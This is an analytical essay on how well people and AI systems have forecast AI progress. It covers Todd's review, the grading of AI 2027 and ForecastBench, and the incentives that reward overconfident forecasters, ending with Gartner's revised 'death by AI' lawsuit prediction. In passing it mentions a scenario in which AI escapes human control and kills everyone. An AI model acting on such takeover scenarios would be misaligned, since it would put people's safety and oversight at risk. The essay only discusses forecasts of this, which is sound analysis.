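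LEAP's first report also shows how easily people misread a forecast. The institute asked panel members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled a scenario of "rapid" progress, and the average expert answered 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It corrected the wording after readers objected that this was like treating a candidate's expected share of the vote as the chance of winning the election.

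### Todd's scoring of eighteen months of forecasts

The widest comparison so far is Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and later joined the LEAP panel. In October 2026 he compared forecasts from superforecasters, the public, AI researchers, company leaders and himself with what had happened over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic.

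| Measure | Others' forecast | Todd's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics | Mostly below Todd's | 32% by end of 2026 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro | Well below Todd's on average | 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Task length in METR's measure | About 3 hours by end of 2026 | 6 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
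| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the current rate | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | No figure for this pair | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | 4% by end of 2025 | Range included the outcome | 5.7% |

The most striking miss was on FrontierMath, where Todd expected AI to reach 97% in 2030. It was nearly there more than three years early. He gives two reasons for his error. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he assumed a rate halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. If a score doubles from 2% to 4% in a given time, the equivalent later step is from 10% to 20%, but he had been thinking of a rise from 10% to 12%.

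Todd is candid about his mistakes, but he chose the questions and graded himself. Most of the questions are about benchmarks or revenue, which have risen quickly and are easy to look up. A list with more questions about robots or how fast hospitals adopt AI might have produced different results.

Todd scored the forecasts in October, although many of them are for the end of 2026. By then, AI could already have passed a predicted level, proving the forecast too low, but nobody could yet show that a forecast was too high. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of frontier AI companies, which he admits may be too optimistic, has until 31 December to come true. Scoring early therefore biases the review toward finding underestimates. This can't explain all of Todd's result, since AI had passed several of the levels predicted for the end of 2026 a year early, but a review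 in January 2027 would be fairer.

Todd's verdict that company leaders have been a little too optimistic is the weakest part of his assessment. His rule of thumb is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18, which is up to three times as long and a large error. Their statements are also harder to score than a LEAP forecast. *Introducing LEAP* quotes Elon Musk saying in December 2024 that it was "increasingly likely" AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025. He gave a date, but no probability and no test for whether it had happened. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. His deadline has not passed. Company leaders also see their own unreleased models, so some of their success may come from inside knowledge that would not help them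 judge distant risks.

Surveyed AI researchers have predicted much slower progress than company leaders have, and their forecasts have been unstable. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date researchers gave for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys held a year apart. The earlier estimate cannot have been very firm if it shifted that far in a year.

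### The Millennium Prize problems

The largest forecasting miss was in mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI's AI seems to have solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the seven famous Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Todd notes that formal validation of the solution could take several years. He adds that by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

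Almost nobody had expected this so soon:

- In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers took part in a survey that asked when AI would solve a problem of this kind. According to Todd, their median answer was about 2054.
- In August and September 2025, LEAP put a similar question to 277 experts, as LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) sets out. The median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 30% or less.
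- Todd himself gave a 7% chance by December 2027.
- In summer 2026, leading human and AI forecasters put the chance for that year at only 5%, according to Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*.

Although these forecasts look different, the LEAP experts and the forecasters of summer 2026 gave similar probabilities for any single year, since a steady chance of about 6% a year adds up to 60% by the end of 2040. One miss of that kind would not discredit anyone. But many AI achievements to which forecasters gave low probabilities have now occurred, nearly all of them earlier than expected.

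Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the progress in mathematics, in July 2025. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, called his forecast "pure fantasy". This case favours a confident enthusiast over a confident sceptic, but it is only one forecast, and Todd found it by looking back for people who had been right.

### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

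Not everybody underestimated AI. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, about where AI would stand at the end of that year. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI trends, published the results, and the forecasts were fairly accurate. Most respondents had heard about the survey on X or in the site's newsletter, and as a group they were close to the popular image of an AI doomer. Half expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something "extremely bad", such as human extinction.

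| Benchmark | Best score when the survey ran | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

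Epoch AI concluded that the median forecasts were mostly accurate, with Cybench as the one exception. This is slightly generous, because the OSWorld forecast was also too low, by nearly 13 points against the corrected result of 72.6% (first reported as 66.3%). Of the five forecasts, two were very close, two were clearly too low and one was too high. The errors were more mixed than those of the LEAP experts, which nearly all ran in one direction.

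On FrontierMath, the newsletter readers seem to have beaten the LEAP panel outright. They expected a score of 40% by the end of 2025. Several months later, Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026, and most of the panel was more cautious than he was. The comparison is rough because the two surveys may have counted different results, but it suggests that following AI closely can matter more than a prestigious position or a good record in geopolitics.

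The survey gives less support to any particular view of when AGI will arrive. Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 were slightly less accurate about the benchmarks than those who expected such machines later, though the difference could easily be chance. Someone can expect test scores to climb quickly and still think the scores have little to do with replacing human workers.

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by a small group called the AI Futures Project, made much more detailed predictions. It described, month by month, AI taking over AI research during 2027 and becoming far more capable than people, and in one of its two endings AI kills everyone. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, graded it in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). For each measurable prediction, they estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario.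 They put the overall pace at about 65% of what was predicted, then revised it to about 75% in July 2026 after a preliminary look at newer data. An event the scenario placed a year after publication would take about 18 months at 65% of the predicted pace, or 16 months at 75%.

The grades for individual predictions vary widely. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual figure was 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than predicted.

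Self-grading leaves many choices to the grader. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored 65% by averaging across categories of prediction, but would have scored 75% by averaging across individual predictions. They reported the lower figure because they thought it was the better guide. They also had to choose how to grade their forecast of the length of software tasks that AI can complete. Progress was at 104% of the pace in their forecasting model, but at 66% of the pace on the graph they had published, which contained an error. An outside examiner would probably have used the graph, since that is what readers saw.

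Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. That is reasonable on the speed of progress, and it counts against people who dismissed the scenario as science fiction because it was dramatic. But the grades so far cover only its first few months, which were about products, test scores and money. The scenario could be nearly right about those and still be completely wrong about the later chapters, in which AI escapes human control.

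### AI systems as forecasters

Since 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute has also been testing whether AI can do the forecasting. Its benchmark, described in *ForecastBench* (2024), uses questions about events that have not happened yet, so a model cannot have read the answers. In the first round the best language model did clearly worse than expert human forecasters.

In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information and combines forecasts from several models. It was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction websites. The evidence for parity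 is weaker for the xAI and Google systems. If they were as accurate as superforecasters, chance would produce a gap as large as theirs only about 15% of the time, so they may well be a little worse.

Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast*. The superforecasters last answered questions for ForecastBench in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would have done on later ones. They had also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, although teamwork is part of what made superforecasters accurate. The AI systems may also be copying prediction markets. One earlier model, GPT-4.5, gave forecasts that correlated at 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown.

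The first two objections are sound. The institute acknowledges that its 2024 comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Whether the AI copied its forecast from a market doesn't matter to somebody who only wants an accurate number, but most questions about AI catastrophe have no good market to copy.

Evidence from Metaculus, which uses current human forecasts, supports the same conclusion as ForecastBench. Its professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by about 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025. That lead fell to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and 0.26 by summer, according to Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The last two leads were too small to distinguish from chance, although four of the ten professionals still beat every individual AI system. Good Judgment had cited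 Metaculus as showing that humans lead "by a large margin", which no longer fits these figures. In *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, it also argues, fairly, that Metaculus professionals are not superforecasters in its sense of the word. As evidence for its own forecasters, it cites a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. Good Judgment says the AI only matched the market, while superforecasters have consistently beaten it, but the test covers one narrow subject and the company is reporting its own success.

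Robert de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compares such contests to exhibition matches. A year earlier, he wrote that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters. He now thinks it is close, though he works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

Some excellent forecasters underestimated the speed of this change. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* reports that Nate Silver, the statistician known for his election forecasts, expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the best humans. The economist Tyler Cowen said it would take one or two. On the evidence so far, Cowen was much closer.

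Alexander reports that AI forecasters tend to underestimate AI, as human forecasters do. Top AI systems and top humans both gave a 5% chance that a Millennium Prize problem would be solved in 2026. Agreement between the two groups wouldn't be much reassurance, because the AI systems learned from human writing and often consult the same markets as humans.

### Separate scores for capability, social effect and harm

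Superforecasters kept their forecasting skill while they were underestimating AI. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares the company's forecasts for 16 US Senate races with prices on Polymarket, a betting site, on the day before the November election. With one race still undecided, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and the market had 0.101 (lower is better). The company was grading itself on only 16 races, but the result is in line with its earlier record in politics.

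A likely explanation is that good forecasters start from base rates and expect most things to change slowly. This works well for elections and wars but badly for quantities that double every few months, as several have in AI. Accuracy depends on the subject as well as the person, so a good record in politics should add only a little weight to someone's forecasts about AI.

The AI Digest's respondents predicted test scores fairly well but were much less accurate about how society would respond. They underestimated how fast companies would buy AI. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined yearly revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey, which gave them a starting figure several months out of date. But even if they had started from the correct $6.4 billion and tripled it, at the top of the growth rates many of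 them were using, they would have reached only $19.2 billion. They also overestimated how much the public would worry about AI. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

Forecasts about the wider economy have been more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and he reports that there has been none. Someone who correctly predicted the 2026 benchmark scores would still have been wrong to infer from them that the economy would be transformed by the same date.

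Forecasts of harm have hardly been tested. The closest the AI Digest survey came was asking about OpenAI's own risk ratings. Respondents gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and it did. Epoch AI explains that many respondents had doubted a model could give meaningful help to someone with only basic training, so they again underestimated capability. A "high" rating means that OpenAI thinks a model could help somebody make such a weapon. It doesn't measure actual attacks. A similar question about AI's power to persuade people was never resolved, because OpenAI dropped the category from its framework in April 2025.

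The respondents' success with benchmarks is a good reason to listen to their next benchmark forecasts, but it lends little support to their estimates of the chance of extinction, which also depend on whether very capable systems would try to harm people and whether anyone could stop them. In the 2022 tournament, participants' short-term accuracy had almost no connection with how much long-term risk they saw. The same limit applies to sceptics. Someone who correctly said that AI would not upend the economy by 2026 has shown some judgement about how quickly businesses change, but their judgement about whether the technology is safe has not yet been tested.

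## Why audiences and markets reward confident forecasts

People in a forecasting tournament earn points for accuracy, but most public commentators don't earn their living by being accurate. A striking forecast can bring them attention, which they can turn into subscribers, book sales and speaking fees. It can also bring clients to those who advise companies or manage money, and it can raise or lower a commentator's standing with colleagues.

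Audiences and markets give much of their reward for a confident forecast within days or weeks. At that point they can see how sure the forecaster sounds, how unusual the claim is and perhaps one famous past success, but they usually can't see how often the forecaster has been wrong. They won't learn whether the new forecast is right until much later, when many of them will have forgotten it. Forecasters can therefore benefit from overconfidence even if audiences want accuracy and no forecaster is lying.

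### Prizes for being right when others are wrong

Economists have studied these incentives most closely in their own profession, where forecasts are numerical and can be checked every year. *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts* (Laster, Bennett and Geoum, 1999) examines why many economists publish, year after year, forecasts far from the consensus, which is the average of many economists' forecasts. The consensus is publicly available and more accurate than almost any individual economist's forecasts, so an economist who cared only about accuracy would copy it.

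Their explanation is that employers value publicity as well as accuracy. Newspapers and newsletters that run forecasting surveys celebrate the winner, sometimes with a photograph. They rarely draw attention to whoever came last, because they want firms to keep taking part.

Suppose 100 economists enter a forecasting contest, and all know there is a 90% chance of avoiding a recession next year. Ninety-five predict no recession, five predict one, and those who are right split the prize equally.

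| Public forecast | Chance of being right | Economists sharing the prize | Expected share for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recession | 0.9 | 95 | 0.0095 |
| Recession | 0.1 | 5 | 0.02 |

Predicting a recession pays about twice as well, so some of the 95 have a reason to switch. Once five have switched, the split is 90 to 10, each economist can expect 1% of the prize, and nobody gains by switching again. Ten economists are now publicly predicting a recession that they privately consider unlikely. They will look like visionaries if the recession comes, but a listener would be wrong to assume that they had seen something the others missed.

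In the full model, an economist who forecasts the value *x* can expect to earn

*w* − *s*(*x* − *μ*)² + *bP* × *f*(*x*)/*n*(*x*).

Here *w* is a base wage, *μ* is the average of the possible outcomes, *f*(*x*) is the chance that *x* happens, *n*(*x*) is the number of economists forecasting *x*, and *P* is the value of publicity. The employer chooses *s*, the penalty for inaccuracy, and *b*, the bonus for publicity. If *b* is zero, everyone forecasts *μ*. If *s* is zero, forecasts spread in proportion to the true probabilities, as in the contest above. When both are positive, the economists whose employers care most about publicity make the most extreme forecasts.

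Laster and colleagues tested that last prediction on 1,197 forecasts of American economic growth that 129 firms gave to the newsletter *Blue Chip Economic Indicators* between 1976 and 1995. Independent forecasters, who have the most to gain from publicity, differed from the consensus by an average of 0.82 percentage points, compared with 0.37 for industrial corporations, which mainly use forecasts for their own planning. The independents also made the largest errors. Beating the consensus was a poor guide to future success, too. Of 38 firms with long records, four beat the consensus in the first half of the period, and none of those four beat it in the second.

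This evidence is indirect. Employer type explained only about 10% of the variation in how far forecasts were from the consensus, and people with unusual opinions may simply prefer to work for themselves.

In the contest model, the mix of public forecasts matches the true odds even though individual economists exaggerate. Someone who counted the forecasts in the example would correctly infer a 10% chance of recession. But the share of commentators who predict AI catastrophe is not an estimate of its probability, because the model depends on forecasters agreeing on the probabilities and on winners collecting a prize. AI commentators disagree deeply about the probabilities, and nobody can collect a prize for predicting extinction.

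Laster and colleagues also suggest a simpler mechanism, which they call the Rolodex hypothesis, after the card index where journalists kept their contacts. A reporter who wants a range of opinions will call a reliable pessimist and a reliable optimist, so holding an extreme view brings publicity. They did not test this idea, but it fits arguments about AI catastrophe better than the contest does, because the publicity doesn't depend on whether the forecast proves correct.

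### Reputation can also make forecasters cautious

A forecaster who wants to impress colleagues may do better by staying close to what others predict. In *The strategy of professional forecasting*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) used one mathematical model to compare this motive with the desire to win a forecasting contest. In the model, all forecasters start with the same public estimate, and each then receives some private evidence. Suppose the public estimate for economic growth is 2%, one forecaster's private evidence points to 6%, and the two are equally reliable. The honest forecast is halfway between, at 4%.

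In the general formulas, *t* is the reliability of the private evidence and *v* is the reliability of the public estimate.

| What the forecaster is trying to do | Weight on private evidence | Weight if *t* = *v* | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | *t*/(*t* + *v*) | 0.50 | 4.0% |
| Win a contest against many rivals | (√(*t*² + 4*tv*) − *t*)/2*v* | 0.62 | 4.5% |
| Look well informed to a trusting audience | (*t*/(*t* + *v*))² | 0.25 | 3.0% |

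In the contest, moving away from 2% means sharing the prize with fewer people. When reputation is at stake, the audience uses the forecast to infer the forecaster's private evidence, and after the outcome it thinks well of forecasters whose evidence was close to the truth. This forecaster has evidence pointing to 6% but expects growth of about 4%, so the evidence will probably look poor. The forecaster would rather the audience thought it had pointed to 4%. An honest person whose evidence pointed to 4% would announce 3%, so the forecaster announces 3%.

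An alert audience will eventually stop taking such figures at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that forecasters can then convey only part of what they know, for instance by saying "high" or "low". This gives forecasters a strategic reason to be imprecise. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani partly confirmed the theory in a laboratory experiment, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*. Participants were more honest when the outcome was more uncertain, and so there was less of a shared estimate to repeat instead of giving their own view.

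Pressure to agree with colleagues could push AI researchers' stated risk estimates in either direction. A researcher whose colleagues all consider the risk negligible has a reason to lower a high estimate, and one whose colleagues all say 50% has a reason to raise a low one.

Forecasters have less incentive to be cautious when they know how good they are. Skilled forecasters have better evidence, so they depart further from the public estimate, and others can imitate them by being bold. Caution also depends on the audience eventually seeing the outcome. Ottaviani and Sørensen contrast their model with an earlier one by Prendergast and Stole, in which managers want to look talented and nobody observes the outcome. In that model, only the incentive to exaggerate remains. Predictions of a distant catastrophe are closer to that case.

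Published economic forecasts mostly show exaggeration. In a study of interest-rate forecasts cited by Laster and colleagues, Ehrbeck and Waldmann found that when an economist moved 0.10 percentage points away from the previous month's consensus, between 0.056 and 0.079 points of that was error. They blamed sincere overconfidence, and *Forecaster (Mis-)Behavior* offers some support for their view. It documents that individual forecasters revise their predictions too far in response to news, and that people who don't forecast professionally do the same. Those people have little professional reputation to protect, so strategic exaggeration can't be the whole explanation, and an AI commentator who exaggerates may be sincere.

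### Why a famous hit can be a bad sign

Audiences often choose forecasters by their successes, particularly those that surprised everyone else. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement.

Suppose inflation jumps unexpectedly in 10 quarters out of 100. A reckless forecaster with no skill predicts a jump in 60 quarters picked at random and can expect to catch six of the ten. A careful forecaster predicts a jump in only eight quarters and catches four. The reckless forecaster has more correctly predicted jumps to mention on television, but has made 58 errors (54 false alarms and four missed jumps), compared with the careful forecaster's ten.

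Denrell and Fang found this pattern in three years of quarterly inflation and interest rate forecasts from the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economists (Warwick Business School, *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*). The analyst who correctly called the most unusual outcomes (six) had the worst overall record. His forecasts missed by 41.5%, while the other analysts missed by an average of 17.4%. In the interview *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, Denrell (2013) gave the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few economists to foresee a rise in inflation. Sohn credited a visit to a Californian jeans maker that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

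The 41.5% figure describes one analyst, and it is unclear whether poor judgement produced it. Denrell said that he and Fang chose the survey because its forecasters had no incentive to make optimistic predictions. But Ottaviani and Sørensen use the same survey as an example of a contest, in which forecasters have an incentive to be extreme. The analyst may have been gambling on purpose, though readers who relied on his forecasts would have been badly served either way.

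Denrell goes too far in saying that successful bold predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all". In the invented example, the reckless forecaster's alarms are right 10% of the time and the careful forecaster's are right 50% of the time. If each raised only two alarms, both would be right about 1% of the time for the reckless forecaster and 25% of the time for the careful one. Two hits would therefore be good evidence of skill if we knew the forecaster had raised only two alarms, but nearly worthless if we didn't know how many there had been.

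### Confidence helps advisers find an audience

When people have no past forecasts to go on, they often treat confidence as a sign of knowledge, a shortcut that Price and Stone (2004) called the confidence heuristic. Their paper, *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, reports three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers who gave the probability that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments, the students tended to prefer the overconfident one.

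In *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)*, Radzevick and Moore (2011) let people sell advice to each other. Advisers were overconfident when each was paired with one customer, and this helped them sell. When several advisers competed for the same customers, they became even more overconfident. Neuroscience Marketing's *Convince with Confidence*, quoting *New Scientist*, describes what appears to be the same research. Volunteers earned cash for guessing people's weights from photographs, and in each of eight rounds they bought advice from one of four advisers. Before buying, they could see how confident each adviser was but not the adviser's guess.

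The more confident advisers sold more from the start, and advisers responded by giving narrower and narrower answers. Buyers began to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their attraction to confidence was stronger. The escalation disappeared when buyers had only one adviser and chose whether to pay. So competition made the advice worse, although it might be expected to drive out bad advisers. Commentators on AI compete with very many rivals for attention.

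Smith and Wooten (2013), in *Pundits*, looked for the same effect outside the laboratory. They chose sport because a game has a definite end, while a stock picker can always say that people haven't waited long enough. During the 2012 baseball playoffs they collected more than a billion Twitter posts and used software to find 1.6 million predictions among them. The software classified each prediction by the strength of its verb, so "destroy" counted as confident but "beat" did not. Smith and Wooten then estimated how accuracy and confidence related to an account's popularity, controlling for factors such as the account's age and how often it posted.

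| Type of pundit | Extra popularity for predicting every game correctly | Extra popularity for always being confident |
|---|---|---|
| Professional | 3.5% | Almost 17% |
| Amateur | 7% | Almost 20% |

Smith and Wooten conclude that the public wants confident pundits. They point out that the pattern was much the same for amateurs, who have no television network telling them how to behave.

The results are suggestive, but this was not an experiment, and lively writers may have attracted followers for their jokes while also happening to use stronger verbs. Followers also had little accuracy to reward. According to Science 2.0, the professionals were right 47% of the time and the amateurs 45%, both worse than a coin toss. A pundit's results over a few weeks of baseball are also mostly luck. A stronger test would need forecasters who differed clearly in skill and followers who could see the difference.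 Even so, any pundit can sound certain about every prediction, although none can get them all right.

Tetlock found only a weak link between fame and inaccuracy among the experts he studied, although famous people might be expected to make worse forecasts if audiences select for confidence.

### When audiences punish confident mistakes

Audiences do turn against confident sources whose mistakes are exposed. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) showed this in two experiments with courtroom testimony, reported in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. In one, as described by The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, people read the accounts of two witnesses to a car accident and at first found the confident witness more credible. After learning that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they had been doing earlier that day, they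 found the unconfident witness more credible.

MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain that people trust confident sources because, without other information, they assume confidence is a valid sign of accuracy. This is reasonable, since in ordinary life confident people often do know more. Once people learn how well a source's confidence matches its accuracy, they rely on that instead.

In *Cheap talk and credibility*, Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested what happens when that information is missing. Their volunteers, mostly students, also guessed weights from photographs, with advice from a fictional adviser. The adviser was about 95% confident on average for some volunteers and about 30% confident for others. Within each group, the adviser was either right about five photographs in a row or wrong about all five.

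In the first experiment, 184 people learned the correct weight after each photograph. They gave their lowest ratings, 2.23, to advisers who were confident and wrong. Advisers who were unsure and wrong got 2.84, and those who were confident and accurate got 4.00. So when feedback was free and immediate, confidence helped only accurate advisers.

In the second experiment, Sah and colleagues divided 377 people into three groups. One group learned how accurate the adviser had been, one did not, and one could find out by giving up a ticket in a prize lottery. The researchers measured persuasion by how far people moved from their first guess toward the adviser's figure, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way).

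| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Persuasion by confident advisers | Persuasion by unsure advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 (difference could be chance) |
| Available for a lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

Without feedback, people moved their answers almost all the way to the confident adviser's, whether or not the adviser was right. When people had to give up a ticket to get feedback, 53% of those with an unsure adviser did so at least once, compared with 35% of those with a confident adviser. Confidence therefore made people less likely to get the feedback that would have exposed a bad adviser.

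The audience for a prediction of catastrophe in 2050 is like the group with no feedback. If the prediction is vague, the audience is closer to the group that had to pay, because someone has to find the old statement, decide what it meant and answer the commentator's objection that it meant something else. Few listeners will bother, especially if the commentator sounds sure. Catastrophe forecasts also differ from body weights in ways that could matter, since people may fear them or have political reasons to believe them. But neither seems likely to make listeners better at spotting errors that nobody has shown them.

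Asking other people is an imperfect substitute for feedback. In an experiment that the researchers described on the website of the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, one group of participants rated their advisers and passed the ratings on to a second group. The ratings were too favourable, and the second group's expectations were even more inflated than the first group's. A commentator's reputation could grow in the same way as each interviewer relies on the previous one's judgement.

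The witnesses in the car-accident experiment lost credibility because of a mistake about something other than the accident. Commentators whose confident near-term claims about AI prove wrong could likewise lose credibility on their long-term claims, provided somebody publicizes the errors. That risk would discourage careless confidence.

Forecasters don't have to sound certain to keep an audience. Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* reports experiments by Celia Gaertig and Joseph Simmons, who compared firm predictions about sport with uncertain ones, such as giving a baseball team a 57% chance of winning. People preferred advisers who seemed confident, but they rated uncertain advice at least as highly as certain advice. A commentator could therefore say firmly that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10% without necessarily losing listeners. False certainty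 may be partly a habit that commentators could drop without losing much.

### Confident reassurance earns the same rewards

These mechanisms can reward confident reassurance as well as confident alarm. In the contest, if a recession were 90% likely and 95 of 100 economists predicted one, the five who predicted growth would each have a larger expected prize. The journalist can keep a permanent optimist in the card index as well as a permanent pessimist. When most guests on a programme are worried about AI, the one who calls the whole subject nonsense stands out.

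Smith and Wooten open with Jim Cramer, the host of an American television programme about investing, who confidently told viewers in March 2008 that the investment bank Bear Stearns was "fine" and that moving their money would be silly. The bank collapsed a week later. Cramer afterwards suggested that being too negative would have caused a mass panic. Like Tetlock's hedgehogs with their "better safe than sorry" excuse, he was defending a forecast by its likely effect on the people who hear it.

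Cramer's mistake came to light quickly because he had named one bank. If he had said that the financial system was basically sound, he could have defended the claim for years. Blanket assurances about AI are even safer to give because they have no deadline, whereas a prediction of disaster by 2030 can be proven wrong in 2031.

Some forecasters also gain from a particular answer. Laster and colleagues cite research by Takatoshi Ito, who found that exchange-rate forecasts leaned toward outcomes that would benefit the forecaster's employer. Laster and colleagues found little sign of a similar lean in their own data on economic growth, but few of the firms in their sample had as clear a stake in the answer as an importer or exporter has in the exchange rate. The stakes are often clear in AI, where investors in AI companies gain if the public feels reassured and consultancies can sell more advice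 on AI risk if their clients feel alarmed.

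## How consultancies profit from predictions and how those predictions have fared

Gartner, an American research and advisory company, makes some of the most widely repeated predictions about AI in business. It is listed on the New York Stock Exchange, so it has to report how it earns its money. The figures below come from its *2025 Annual Report*.

| Part of the business | What clients pay for | Revenue in 2025 | Share |
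|---|---|---|---|
| Insights | Subscriptions to research and access to analysts | $5,073 million | 78.1% |
| Conferences | Events for executives | $645 million | 9.9% |
| Consulting | Custom analysis and project work | $552 million | 8.5% |
| Other | Remaining activities | $227 million | 3.5% |

The subscription business is also Gartner's most profitable, with a margin of 77%. The value of its contracts divided by the number of client organizations is about $390,000 a year. More than three-quarters of the contracts run for several years, and clients pay in advance, so a client who notices a failed prediction may not be able to leave for some time. Gartner has a reason to keep clients satisfied because it needs them to renew, but a client can be satisfied with Gartner's advice on buying software without ever checking a prediction.

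Gartner does not separately report what it earns from predictions, and the predictions seem to serve partly as advertising. Journalists get the headline predictions free, while clients can read longer versions in the paid research. On its public web page *AI's Influence Runs Deeper Than You Think*, Gartner describes five of its ten predictions for 2026 and invites readers to get in touch for the full list, although its original press release named all ten.

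Forrester, a competitor of Gartner, let clients read most of its 2026 predictions a week before everyone else, according to its *How Accurate Were Our Predictions For 2025?* (2025). Renee Murphy, a Forrester analyst, told Tech Monitor, a business technology publication, that the firm's security and risk predictions sell well. Technology suppliers also use analysts' predictions to justify their product strategies. Many of those suppliers are potential Gartner customers, since Gartner advises companies that sell technology as well as companies that buy it.

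In their letter to shareholders, Gartner's chief executive and finance chief say that software analyses what clients search for and ask about, and that analysts then write about those priorities. They describe AI as a "long-term growth runway" and the value of client contracts as the company's most important metric. They do not mention how accurate Gartner's predictions have been.

These facts show that Gartner earns more when executives want advice about AI, but not that its analysts exaggerate dangers to create that demand. Executives who hope to profit from AI also pay for advice, and the letter says much more about helping them than about protecting them from harm. An analyst can choose a topic because clients are asking about it and still report on it honestly. The evidence best supports a limited inference about motive, which is that a memorable prediction brings Gartner publicity straight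 away and a wrong one does it no obvious harm.

### The "death by AI" prediction

Gartner (2025) predicted at a conference in Orlando on 21 October 2025 that "death by AI" legal claims would exceed 1,000 by the end of 2026 "due to insufficient AI risk guardrails". A later copy of the press release in the Gartner newsroom has the same date but a threshold of 2,000.

A release that Gartner posted in Australia on 22 October has the lower figure, 1,000, which Gartner originally used in the United States too. It appeared in early copies of the American press release and Gartner's page of conference highlights, and SiliconANGLE's *Gartner predicts AI will upend job markets, trigger lawsuits* (2025) reported it on the morning of the announcement. Gartner later doubled the figure in the American release and on the highlights page.

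Neither page has a note explaining the change. Gartner's *Corrections 2025* (2025), a public list of corrections to its research, includes corrections as minor as the location of a software vendor's headquarters, as well as a survey result changed from 70% to 78%. It has no entry for the "death by AI" prediction between 21 October and the end of December. The list may not cover press releases, and Gartner may have made the change in 2026, so the missing entry doesn't prove concealment.

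The change may have an innocent explanation, which is that somebody noticed the release didn't match the underlying research and corrected it. Gartner also lowered another figure in the release, the share of monetary transactions that would be "programmable" by 2030, from 22% to 20%. We would not expect one figure to go up and the other down if the aim had been to make everything sound more dramatic. But because Gartner didn't announce the correction, two predictions are now in circulation. If there are 1,500 claims by 31 December, the version that reporters first saw will be right and the one on Gartner's website will be wrong.

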